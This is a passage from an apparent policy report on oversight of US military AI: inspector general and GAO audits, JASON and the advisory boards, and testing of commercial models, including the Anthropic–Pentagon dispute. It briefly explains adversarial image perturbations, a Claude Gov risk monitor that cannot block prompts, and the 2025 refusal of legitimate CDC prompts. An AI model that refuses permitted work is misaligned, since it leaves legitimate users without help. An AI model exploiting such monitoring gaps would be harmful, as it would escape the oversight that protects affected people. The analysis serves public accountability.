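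Evaluators completed the DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* in February 2026, but the report is classified. Its public listing shows one recommendation, still open, with the words "Report is Classified" in place of the recommendation's text.

The public reports cover governance, security, contracts and policy. Most evaluations of AI in intelligence work are classified, including two of the three on Maven. The claim that audits seldom test how a model behaves is therefore well supported only for public audits. The classified evaluators may have checked Maven's labels for accuracy on thousands of images, or they may have reviewed only documents such as meeting minutes. The inspector general could settle this by publishing each classified report's methods in general terms, such as whether the evaluators ran the software or examined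 its test data.

On June 29, 2026, the office announced a follow-up on open recommendations from five earlier reports. The 2023 report on language technology and the 2026 report on Maven are classified. The others are the 2024 evaluation of the CDAO and two advisories on quantum technology. The follow-up does not cover the joint NSA evaluation. Evaluators will check whether officials have carried out the recommendations, which is useful, but they will not re-examine the systems.

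The 2024 evaluation is on the list even though the Pentagon has since issued the CDAO's charter, which GAO cites. The recommendation could be closed only after the Pentagon had published both the charter and the instruction, so in June 2026 the instruction was probably either still unpublished or missing the definitions the evaluators wanted.

### The removal of the inspector general

Inspector General Robert Storch released the CDAO evaluation in November 2024 and described it in DoD OIG's press release as part of a series on the Pentagon's use of AI. President Trump removed him in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A president may remove inspectors general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 law, detailed reasons specific to the case. Trump gave neither. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that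 the removals had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because the president could then send the notice and remove them again a month later.

An acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, ran the office while the Senate considered Trump's nominee, Platte Moring. There is no public evidence that Storch was removed because of AI, and the work on AI continued. The same assistant inspector general, Randolph Stone, signed both the 2024 evaluation and the 2026 follow-up memo. But an inspector general who saw Storch's removal may be more careful not to embarrass the president. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a softer question or a delayed report, especially when the report is secret.

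Hegseth has also tried to change how inspectors general handle complaints. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he called the process "weaponized" and promised an end to frivolous and anonymous complaints. He had some reason to want faster decisions, since an investigation can stall an officer's career for years even if it finds nothing. But the change could discourage useful reports about AI. If a sergeant notices that a tank-finding model keeps marking school buses as tanks, an inspector general is one of the few people who can lawfully hear the complaint, because the sergeant can't take the classified pictures to a reporter or a professor. The Inspector General Act still generally protects the names of employees who complain to the Pentagon's own inspector general.

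### GAO's independence and its limits

GAO is part of the legislative branch, so the secretary of defense can't stop its audits. The comptroller general, who leads it, serves a single 15-year term. The president chooses this person with the Senate's consent, after a commission of legislators recommends candidates. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general early, by impeachment or a joint resolution. GAO is more independent than any other reviewer discussed so far in how its head is appointed and removed. The last comptroller general, Gene Dodaro, finished his term in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head.

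GAO's independence is stronger than its access to information. It can sue an agency for records, but it has no general power to make officials talk. GAO reported that the White House budget and science offices declined to meet its auditors for a review of federal AI requirements finished in September 2025, although the science office sent written comments.

The largest gap concerns intelligence. GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2011, the director of national intelligence directed intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO in general, but usually to withhold information about collection operations, analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. The reasoning is that the intelligence committees in Congress already oversee these subjects, and that limiting who sees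 the information reduces the risk of leaks.

The line between weapons and analytical techniques is awkward to apply to AI, because the same model can be used as either. If the Army puts a tank-finding model on a drone, the model is part of a weapon, and GAO can audit the program much as it audits a truck program. If the NGA uses the same model to search satellite pictures, an official could call it an analytical technique and refuse the audit, even though the model would make the same mistakes. Maven falls on both sides of this line because both intelligence analysts and commanders use it.

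GAO has employees with clearances and issues classified reports. It can review how intelligence agencies manage AI, as it did in 2025 and 2026. But it often starts from the Pentagon's own list of systems, and auditors can't choose to review a system they don't know exists. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is the broadest public audit of safety practices in military AI. It covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its principles and procedures for safe and trustworthy AI. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets" for putting them into practice, covering governance, troops' trust, the product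 life cycle, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 lines of effort.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review in its report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Defense Intelligence Agency, NGA, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition, which is what the tank-finding model does, and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multistep tasks with little supervision. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) report many of the answers.

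| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Took at least one step on governance for the project | 10 |
| Have set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in guidance | 9 |
| Have taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Identified risks of using the project in operations | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
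| No project requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The most important finding is probably that four projects lacked matching requirements, because requirements determine what a contractor must deliver. If the tank-finding model's requirements include a detection rate and a weight limit but nothing about letting operators switch the model off, the company can leave out the switch and still get paid. The principles would then not bind anyone outside the government, and they are not strict rules inside it either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that they come from a memo and not from a formal instruction, although the department has signaled that its staff should follow them.

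The three answers about monitoring are harder to interpret. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage. An official who doesn't yet know how a prototype will be used can give such an answer honestly, but the same answer would be alarming for a system close to deployment.

The six projects with identified risks may be better than the four with none. Any system that recognizes targets automatically has operational risks, so a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. The four teams that had identified none may have safe office software, or they may not have checked.

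### How far the survey can be generalized

GAO's survey is good evidence that these gaps exist, but it provides little evidence of how common they are. GAO says its ten cases do not represent the department. CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects as of February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of known projects. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a rate of about 7 to 65 percent across all projects, at 95 percent confidence. Because the sample was not random, even that range is unreliable.

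The answers are also self-reports. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, GAO collected them from the offices responsible for the projects, and it updated its project summaries through March 2026. Officials who know that Congress will read the results have a reason to make their work look orderly, so an unflattering answer such as "I don't know" is more believable than a flattering one such as "Yes, we will monitor the outputs."

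The survey is also limited by its timing, because the officials answered months before Hegseth issued his January 2026 strategy, which called for an "AI first" force and set new development deadlines. Since then, teams may have become less careful, or the pressure to field systems may have forced them to settle questions such as who will monitor the outputs. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

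### Missing tools in classified work and opaque commercial models

Two answers from inside the military directly concern the main obstacles to safety review. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps response stated that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Pentagon's best-known tool of this kind is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which DoD OIG describes as a voluntary process for identifying, tracking and improving how well a project follows the ethical principles and good practice.

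Suppose a Marine team is preparing the tank-finding model. The model, its imagery and its error rates are all on a secret network, where the toolkit is not available. The team could use the toolkit on an ordinary network and leave out everything secret, but it could not record that the model fails on a certain kind of netting, which is the risk most worth tracking. It could rebuild the process by hand on the secret network. It could also skip the process, which is voluntary, and a team with a deadline probably will.

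In this case, the people building a system apparently couldn't use their own department's safety tools because of secrecy, even though they had every clearance they needed. The projects with the most dangerous uses are also the likeliest to be classified, so the tools may be missing where they would help most. This is one answer from one service, and other parts of the department may have their own tools on secret networks. But the gap should be easier to fix than most of the problems here, because someone only has to copy the software to the secret network, get it accredited there and keep it up to date, without revealing anything to an enemy.

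The Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Defense Innovation Unit found much the same in its 2022 review, so the problem has lasted for several years.

An auditor can do less about data an agency never obtained than about data it refuses to hand over. GAO can demand the Air Force's records on a model, but those records won't include training data the Air Force never received. The inspector general could subpoena the company, but it would be much cheaper for the Air Force to buy the right to the data at the start, when it can still choose another supplier. Companies have legitimate reasons for reluctance, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of training sources, but a contract could let a few cleared testers see the list without giving the Air Force a copy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence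 Acquisitions* (2026), an April review that included the Pentagon's purchases, recommended that agencies collect the lessons of past AI contracts and apply them to later ones, and the Air Force's experience would be a good place to start.

### The state of the Responsible AI program

The Pentagon set up a Responsible AI Working Council in May 2021 so that its services and agencies could solve shared problems. According to CDAO officials, the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. Because both of these are safety work, the gap looks more like the result of a staff too small to handle several projects at once than of indifference to safety.

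Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan. While building its own oversight structure, the Air Force struggled to find out what other components were doing. It might have had to work out things another component had already learned, such as how the Army would write a monitoring requirement for target recognition. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

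Staffing is a bigger problem. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten Responsible AI positions in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three were filled, or one person for every 126 known AI projects. The division mainly gives guidance and tools to others, so it does not need to examine each project itself. Still, the officials GAO surveyed said that more access to people who understand the guidelines would help them. The CDAO told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured.

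In April 2026, almost four years into the 2022 plan, CDAO records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as incomplete. The count doesn't reflect how much work each line requires. One may require a component to name a contact person, while another may require it to build a method for testing models.

Pentagon leaders have changed the meaning of Responsible AI. The department originally argued that it speeds up adoption, because troops will use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth kept the term but specified that Responsible AI should use models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. This means a company's restrictions on how customers may use its model should not bind the military. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect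 alignment".

Hegseth could be right about some systems. If an enemy fields working drone swarms two years earlier, the harm could be far greater than the harm from a few badly documented models. But the argument applies much better to long development schedules than to the steps that GAO found missing. Writing a one-page charter for a council, hiring seven people and putting a toolkit on a secret network would cause very little delay. Skipping these steps may not even save time if a model fails in its first week and troops stop trusting it.

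GAO recommended that the CDAO write the charter and address its staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations in an email. It had carried out neither by October 22, and it did not answer Eisner's question about when it would.

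Three weeks later the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America, citing the department's announcement, reported that the office's programs, contracts and partnerships would continue without interruption. The announcement describes a mission of putting these tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". The new name does not change any existing regulation, but it adds to the problem the inspector general found in 2024, because the rules and recommendations that assign duties to the office now refer to it by its old name.

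It is also unclear who will carry out the recommendations, since a source told Vincent that several senior roles were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that removing officials' names from the office's website during a transition weakens trust. GAO has set no date for completion and will update the status of its recommendations once it confirms what the department has done.

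## JASON and other panels of outside scientists

Auditors can find out that a program skipped a test, but few could explain why the tank-finding model fails in snow. The government can take such questions to university scientists who already hold clearances. The best-known group is JASON, which has advised on secret technology since about 1960. Asking JASON is probably the closest the United States comes to giving the computer vision professor a clearance and a place to work in a SCIF. But JASON studies only what an agency pays it to study, and no public JASON report appears to have examined the safety of a particular AI system in military use.

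### How a JASON study runs

JASON has about 70 members, according to a May 2026 contract notice (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that works for the government, handles their travel, clearances and paperwork under a contract with the Pentagon. Any agency that wants a study adds an order to that contract. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official who describes these orders as small contracts in themselves.

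If the Army wanted to know why its tank-finding model fails in snow, it would write down the question and pay for a study. JASON members with suitable clearances would then hear briefings from the company that built the model, the testers and perhaps the intelligence analysts who supplied the pictures. They would question the briefers, work on the problem together for part of the summer and write a report. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* explains that the sponsor owns the report, so the Army would have a large say in who reads it.

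JASON works mostly in the summer but also meets at other times of year. In 2011 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2011) posted the program of a closed fall meeting and asked the government to release that year's studies, including "Domestic Nuclear Surge Operations".

Few other outsiders can get as far into a secret program as JASON's scientists. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) summarizes the 2026 contract requirements, which include an accredited SCIF and clearance support up to the level of special access programs. Each scientist would still need to be on the specific program's access list.

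It is less clear how much of JASON's work the public gets to see. FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* puts the unclassified share at about half, but FAS wrote in December 2020 that most of JASON's products were classified or otherwise restricted. Both could be right, because an agency can withhold an unclassified report. The Department of Agriculture withheld a 2016 JASON study of ways to evaluate crop production, and its lawyers argued that the study was part of the department's internal deliberations. If that argument is valid, the Army could probably use it to withhold an unclassified report on its snow problem.

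### How JASON differs from a formal advisory committee

JASON's members choose new members themselves, so a secretary of defense can't fill the group with allies. FAS contrasts this with the first Trump administration's appointments to another Pentagon panel, the Defense Business Board. But outsiders can't easily check who JASON's members are. According to an older profile by the Nautilus Institute, no comprehensive list exists, and professors who belong to JASON rarely mention it. The contractor must follow conflict-of-interest rules, but a reader of the snow study might be unable to tell whether one of its authors also consults for the company that built the model.

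Most outside panels that advise federal agencies fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. JASON, which works through a contractor, does not operate as one of these committees. The Pentagon's new Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB) is a committee under the Act, and it held a closed three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), published a month earlier, lists the agenda, the federal officer in charge and the legal grounds for excluding the public.

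| | JASON | A formal board such as the STIB |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | Existing members | The department |
| Who sets the question | The agency that pays | The department, sometimes because of a law |
| Public notice of meetings | No general duty | A legal duty, even for closed meetings |
| Comments from outsiders | By invitation | Anyone may send a written statement, which becomes public |
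| Who receives the findings | The agency that paid | The secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering |

JASON is better protected from political appointments, and the formal board is easier for outsiders to track. Both would close discussions of the tank-finding model's error rates to reporters.

### JASON's 2017 study of AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any intellectual task a person can. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reproduces the office's four questions. The first was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in general. The second was whether machines could reason and plan in large, uncertain situations. The third was whether scientists understood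 human social thinking well enough to build systems that people would trust and that could represent their users' goals. The fourth was whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people want.

Seventeen people briefed JASON over three days for its best-known study of AI, among them Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. David Han, an official in the research office that sponsored the study, arranged the briefings. All of them were unclassified, and JASON wrote that nobody had briefed it on any Pentagon development effort or established program. The study therefore made no use of JASON's access to secrets, the group's main advantage over other academics.

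JASON answered the last question by saying that methods for verifying AI agents were immature. It considered deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to be weak on the "ilities", an engineering term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. A trained network can have billions of internal numbers, whose values depend on the training data and the order in which the network processed them. Nobody can work out from those numbers how the network will respond to every possible input. A color picture with 1,000 pixels on each side consists of three million values, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the pictures a camera might produce.

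JASON illustrated the problem with an experiment by other researchers. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers calculated which small change to the pixels would most directly shift the classification toward "gibbon" and added a faint version of it to the photograph. People still saw a panda, but the network now classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON concluded that networks of this kind would always have such pockets of error, and that the mistakes were probably intolerable in military systems. For the tank-finding model, the equivalent might be a pattern of paint that a soldier would hardly notice.

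The group also discussed automatic target recognition. Engineers once had to build careful models of each target by hand, and they struggled to predict which other objects the software would mistake for it because they would have had to model those too. With machine learning, they can collect pictures of targets and non-targets and retrain the software whenever a new target appears. JASON saw this as an advantage only for weapons that the military can update easily. It also wanted requirements to include error rates and wanted testers to look for failures outside the expected conditions. Some mistakes are much worse than others, and in JASON's view developers can't anticipate all the serious ones. The group therefore recommended saving operational data for research wherever possible.

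### How the 2017 judgments have aged

JASON's findings on reliability have held up well. Eight years later, a Department of Defense testing guidebook (2025) still described traditional comprehensive testing as infeasible for many AI components, for much the same reasons: opaque models, sensitivity to small changes in input and a complicated dependence on training data. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) was still proposing ways to provide assurance. Most of its authors worked in the Pentagon's AI office.

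JASON's forecast about general AI has held up poorly. JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI, argued that progress was still happening one domain at a time, and recommended only a modest research portfolio. Later in 2017, researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls the transformer a major breakthrough. One model can now write software, translate, solve research problems in mathematics and interpret photographs. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an effort to speed up its use of general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

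JASON's view was common at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still reported that experts generally agreed general AI was many decades away. A panel independent of the Pentagon can correct the Pentagon's wishful thinking, but it is much less likely to correct a mistake that most of its briefers share.

JASON relied on the same forecast when it dismissed existential threats from AI, writing that claims of such threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity, agreed that such threats were unlikely in the near term but thought autonomous weapons were the urgent issue. JASON's conclusion is a poor guide now because it rested largely on the lack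 of progress toward AGI at the time.

JASON was less consistent about self-driving vehicles. In its summary, it wrote that policy limited them more than technology did. In the chapter on military uses, it expected autonomous ground vehicles to need at least a decade of challenging work, because of snow, missing lane markings and countless other slightly unusual situations. The second judgment looks more careful and is more relevant to weapons.

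JASON's next public study of AI, from December 2017, was about health care. ExecutiveBiz reports that it called for better infrastructure for health data and policies to make large computational models reproducible. These are sensible safety measures, but the study was not about weapons. HigherGov's list of topics for JASON's 2021 contract includes space architecture, unusual sensors and the aging of plutonium, but nothing explicitly about AI. The list gives only examples, and a classified study of a military AI system could exist. If one does, outsiders don't know what the scientists saw or whether anyone acted on their advice.

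### Who pays for JASON

In November 2018, the Pentagon began a competition to run the JASON program for another five years. It planned to announce the winner in mid-March 2019 but canceled the competition on March 28, just before JASON's existing five-year contract ended.

According to the cancellation letter, the research office now needed only one study, so a contract for many no longer made economic sense. But a person familiar with JASON told Defense One that the program needed 10 to 15 studies a year to function, and other agencies ordered theirs through the same contract. JASON's next contract had a ceiling of about $47 million over roughly five and a half years, so the possible savings were tiny compared with the $104 billion the Pentagon was requesting for research and engineering when it canceled the contract. An official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know why the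 Pentagon had canceled it.

There may also have been little demand for JASON's advice. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official saw no sinister motive in the cancellation. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Center for a New American Security thought losing access to scientists was a problem, but wanted to know who had used JASON's advice and whether it had helped.

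The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, kept JASON going because it wanted studies of its own. Within a month it was looking for a contractor to run the program. Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis", but the Pentagon requested no money for the group for fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for JASON's overhead. In early 2021 MITRE, the only bidder, won the new contract, which was worth up to $46,980,753 according to the award notice in Defense Daily.

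That contract ran low on money and time in 2026. In March the Pentagon raised the contract's spending limit, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), and moved the last date for new orders from March 31 to August 27. It also gave MITRE an order worth up to $7.0 million to support the program until February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). In May it asked possible successors to come forward by early June. It intended to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centers because it wanted unbiased research.

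No successor contract appears to have become public by early December. MITRE's order should keep the program staffed through February, but agencies have not been able to order new studies under the old contract since August, unless the Pentagon extended it again. This is probably an ordinary delay, because the Pentagon was looking for someone to run JASON in May, whereas in 2019 it was trying to stop sponsoring the group.

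JASON survived 2019 because it had a customer outside the Pentagon and supporters in Congress. Their support protects the group more than it protects individual studies, since an agency that dislikes a report can stop ordering studies. JASON's contract also comes from the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who is one of the officials who approve self-targeting weapons, so a harsh report on the tank-finding model could embarrass the official whose office pays for JASON.

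There is some evidence that JASON would write a harsh report anyway. Aftergood (2010), in *JASON*, describes a 2009 study in which the group told the Pentagon that its basic research had suffered "an exodus of scientific and technical expertise" over the previous decade. The Pentagon kept using JASON for years afterwards.

### The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board

Until 2026 the Pentagon also had two formal boards that worked on AI. The Defense Science Board dated from the 1950s, usually met in private and wrote technical reports for military leaders and Congress. It studied autonomy as a whole in 2012 and 2016, and in the second study it urged the Pentagon to adopt the technology faster while building justified trust in it. The board could also examine a particular weapon, as it did with the Patriot missile system after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft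 in 2003.

In an October 2016 report on underwater drones, which FAS quotes, the board noted that a drone places fewer demands on its autonomous software if it can communicate from time to time. Likewise, if the loitering munition can send doubtful pictures to an operator, its model doesn't have to identify every bus correctly.

The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, was more public. It held open meetings, and its members included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In 2019 it proposed the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted the following year. The board thus influenced policy for the whole department more visibly than JASON's AI study or the Defense Science Board's work on autonomy did, but its principles used broad terms. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* finds only "responsible" and "traceable" truly specific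 to defense, and suggests adapting the other principles to the vocabulary of NIST, the civilian standards agency.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth merged the two boards into the STIB on January 29, 2026. In its announcement, the War Department (2026) complained of "indecisive overlapping groups" and promised speed and clarity. George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026) describes the new board's task as judging the value of emerging technology and making sure the military applies it quickly. A board with that task can still study safety but has less reason to recommend a delay.

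Defense One reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the innovation board's principles. The principles still apply to the senior review under Directive 3000.09. A former senior defense official told Defense One that such policies are "window dressing" as long as testing standards stay high, because bad software would then never reach troops. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but it makes the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office matter more. The official was less worried about those cuts because the services do the first tests and have the most reason to protect their own troops, but the services have less incentive to protect bystanders.

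A Pentagon spokesperson did not answer Defense One's question about whether the new board would meet in public. The board's closed May meeting was about a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, a subject Congress had set in the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act. Congress could likewise require the board to examine a question about AI, such as target recognition in bad weather. Congress would then choose the question, although the Pentagon would still appoint the reviewers.

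### What a cleared panel could find

A panel of cleared scientists could review the tank-finding model in ways that few auditors could. Its members might notice, for example, that all the test pictures came from ten flights. If several programs used the same model and each gave the panel access, it could compare their results. Most of the members have university jobs, so their income would not depend on the munition.

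The scientists would still have to answer the Army's question. If the Army asked how to improve the model's accuracy in snow, they could answer that question well and never consider whether three seconds is long enough for an operator to recognize a bus. They could raise the issue anyway, but the Army might not have arranged any briefings on it.

Unlike the inspector general and GAO, JASON has no legal power to demand data. If the company that built the model refuses to share its training data, the scientists can say in their report that they didn't see it, but that helps only the people allowed to read the report. The reports are also "purely advisory", as Aftergood told Motherboard, so the Army could field the munition despite that warning.

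Sponsors could easily make these limits public. The 2017 study includes the exact questions, the names of the briefers and a clear statement that JASON saw no classified programs. For a secret study, the sponsor could at least publish the general question and say whether the panel asked for data it didn't get.

The shortage of people is harder to fix. JASON has about 70 members across many sciences, so only some of them can know machine learning well. Those who do may have ties to the companies whose models they would review. At 15 studies a year, JASON would need about 25 years to examine all 378 of the Pentagon's known AI projects, even if it did no other work. It would probably do more good by studying problems that many of these projects share, such as how much testing a model needs after developers retrain it.

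## Tests by AI companies and civilian agencies

The company that trained a commercial model can test it far more thoroughly than a panel of visiting scientists could, and without anyone's permission. The Pentagon now uses several commercial models for classified work. But a company can lose the ability to monitor its model once the military installs it on a classified network.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

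Much of what the public knows about these tests comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the large language model Claude, sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes a fairly detailed account of the process among its undisputed facts.

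A company needs a clearance of its own, and the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude Gov models, which are made for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model's security and performance, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

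If the model passes its tests, people use it inside other software. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude to analyze intelligence data through Maven. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model also doesn't change by itself, because an update means training and testing a replacement.

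Suppose the tank-finding model flags a vehicle, and an analyst asks Claude Gov whether intercepted messages from the area support the alert. Claude mistranslates a message about a bus garage and answers yes.

The analyst could catch the mistake by reading the original, if they had enough time and knew the language well enough. The cloud company keeps the servers running, but its staff have no reason to check a translation and probably no need to know what the messages contain. Anthropic's cleared employees could help explain the error if the military brought it to them. Everyone else at Anthropic would still believe that the model translates well.

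Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. It probably wouldn't help here anyway, because the analyst's request was reasonable.

### What tests on the public version can show

Anthropic trains the public version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps only some of these protections. Its monitor cannot intervene, and the usage policy for military platforms allows uses that the public policy restricts, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

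These differences can matter a lot. Suppose the public model's training leads it to refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and the safeguards stop four of the other five. In a test of the public product, one request would get through. Without the safeguards, five would, even if the model were identical.

The military has good reasons to want a version that differs from the commercial one. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. An intelligence analyst who asks about nerve agents is more likely to need an answer than a member of the public who asks the same question. But if the military version is changed to refuse less, published refusal rates are a poor guide to how often it refuses.

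Tests of basic skills, such as translating a news article, probably carry over to military use better than tests of refusals, but intercepted messages full of slang and code words are very different from news articles. The military may also add its own instructions. For example, a model instructed to always give a best guess may stop flagging uncertain answers.

Tools widen the gap between a model's test results and its performance in use, because a model that can use other software can act on its mistakes. If a model made errors on 1 percent of steps, and the errors were independent, it would make at least one error in about 18 percent of 20-step tasks. A company that tested only single answers would report an error rate of 1 percent.

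The Pentagon's tests are more relevant than the company's because the Pentagon tests the version that analysts will use. But outsiders can't see the results, and DOT&E's testing manual doesn't yet cover generative AI.

### The January 2026 strategy

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth set out to end such restrictions in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. Defense One (2026) quotes the instruction to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier could then no longer forbid lawful uses, although it could still object to illegal ones.

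Because US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, a supplier would have little basis to object to them. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, and they can change their minds without telling the supplier.

The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Much of the safety review described in earlier sections is required by directives and manuals. On its face, the board's authority could allow it to waive some of these requirements, including those in DOT&E's testing manual.

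### What Anthropic and the Pentagon asked for

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the platform as a service for controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the dispute wasn't about classified work at first. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

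Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

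The Pentagon mainly objected to a company having any say over military operations. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

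The Pentagon reasonably argues that a commander under attack can't wait for a company's policy team to respond, and that voters never chose that team. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, emphasizing the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

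At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second implies that it is essential.

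Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the California court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

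### Two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. By then, the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could reach deployed models through a back door, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which it attributed largely to the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, though she agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any company it chooses.

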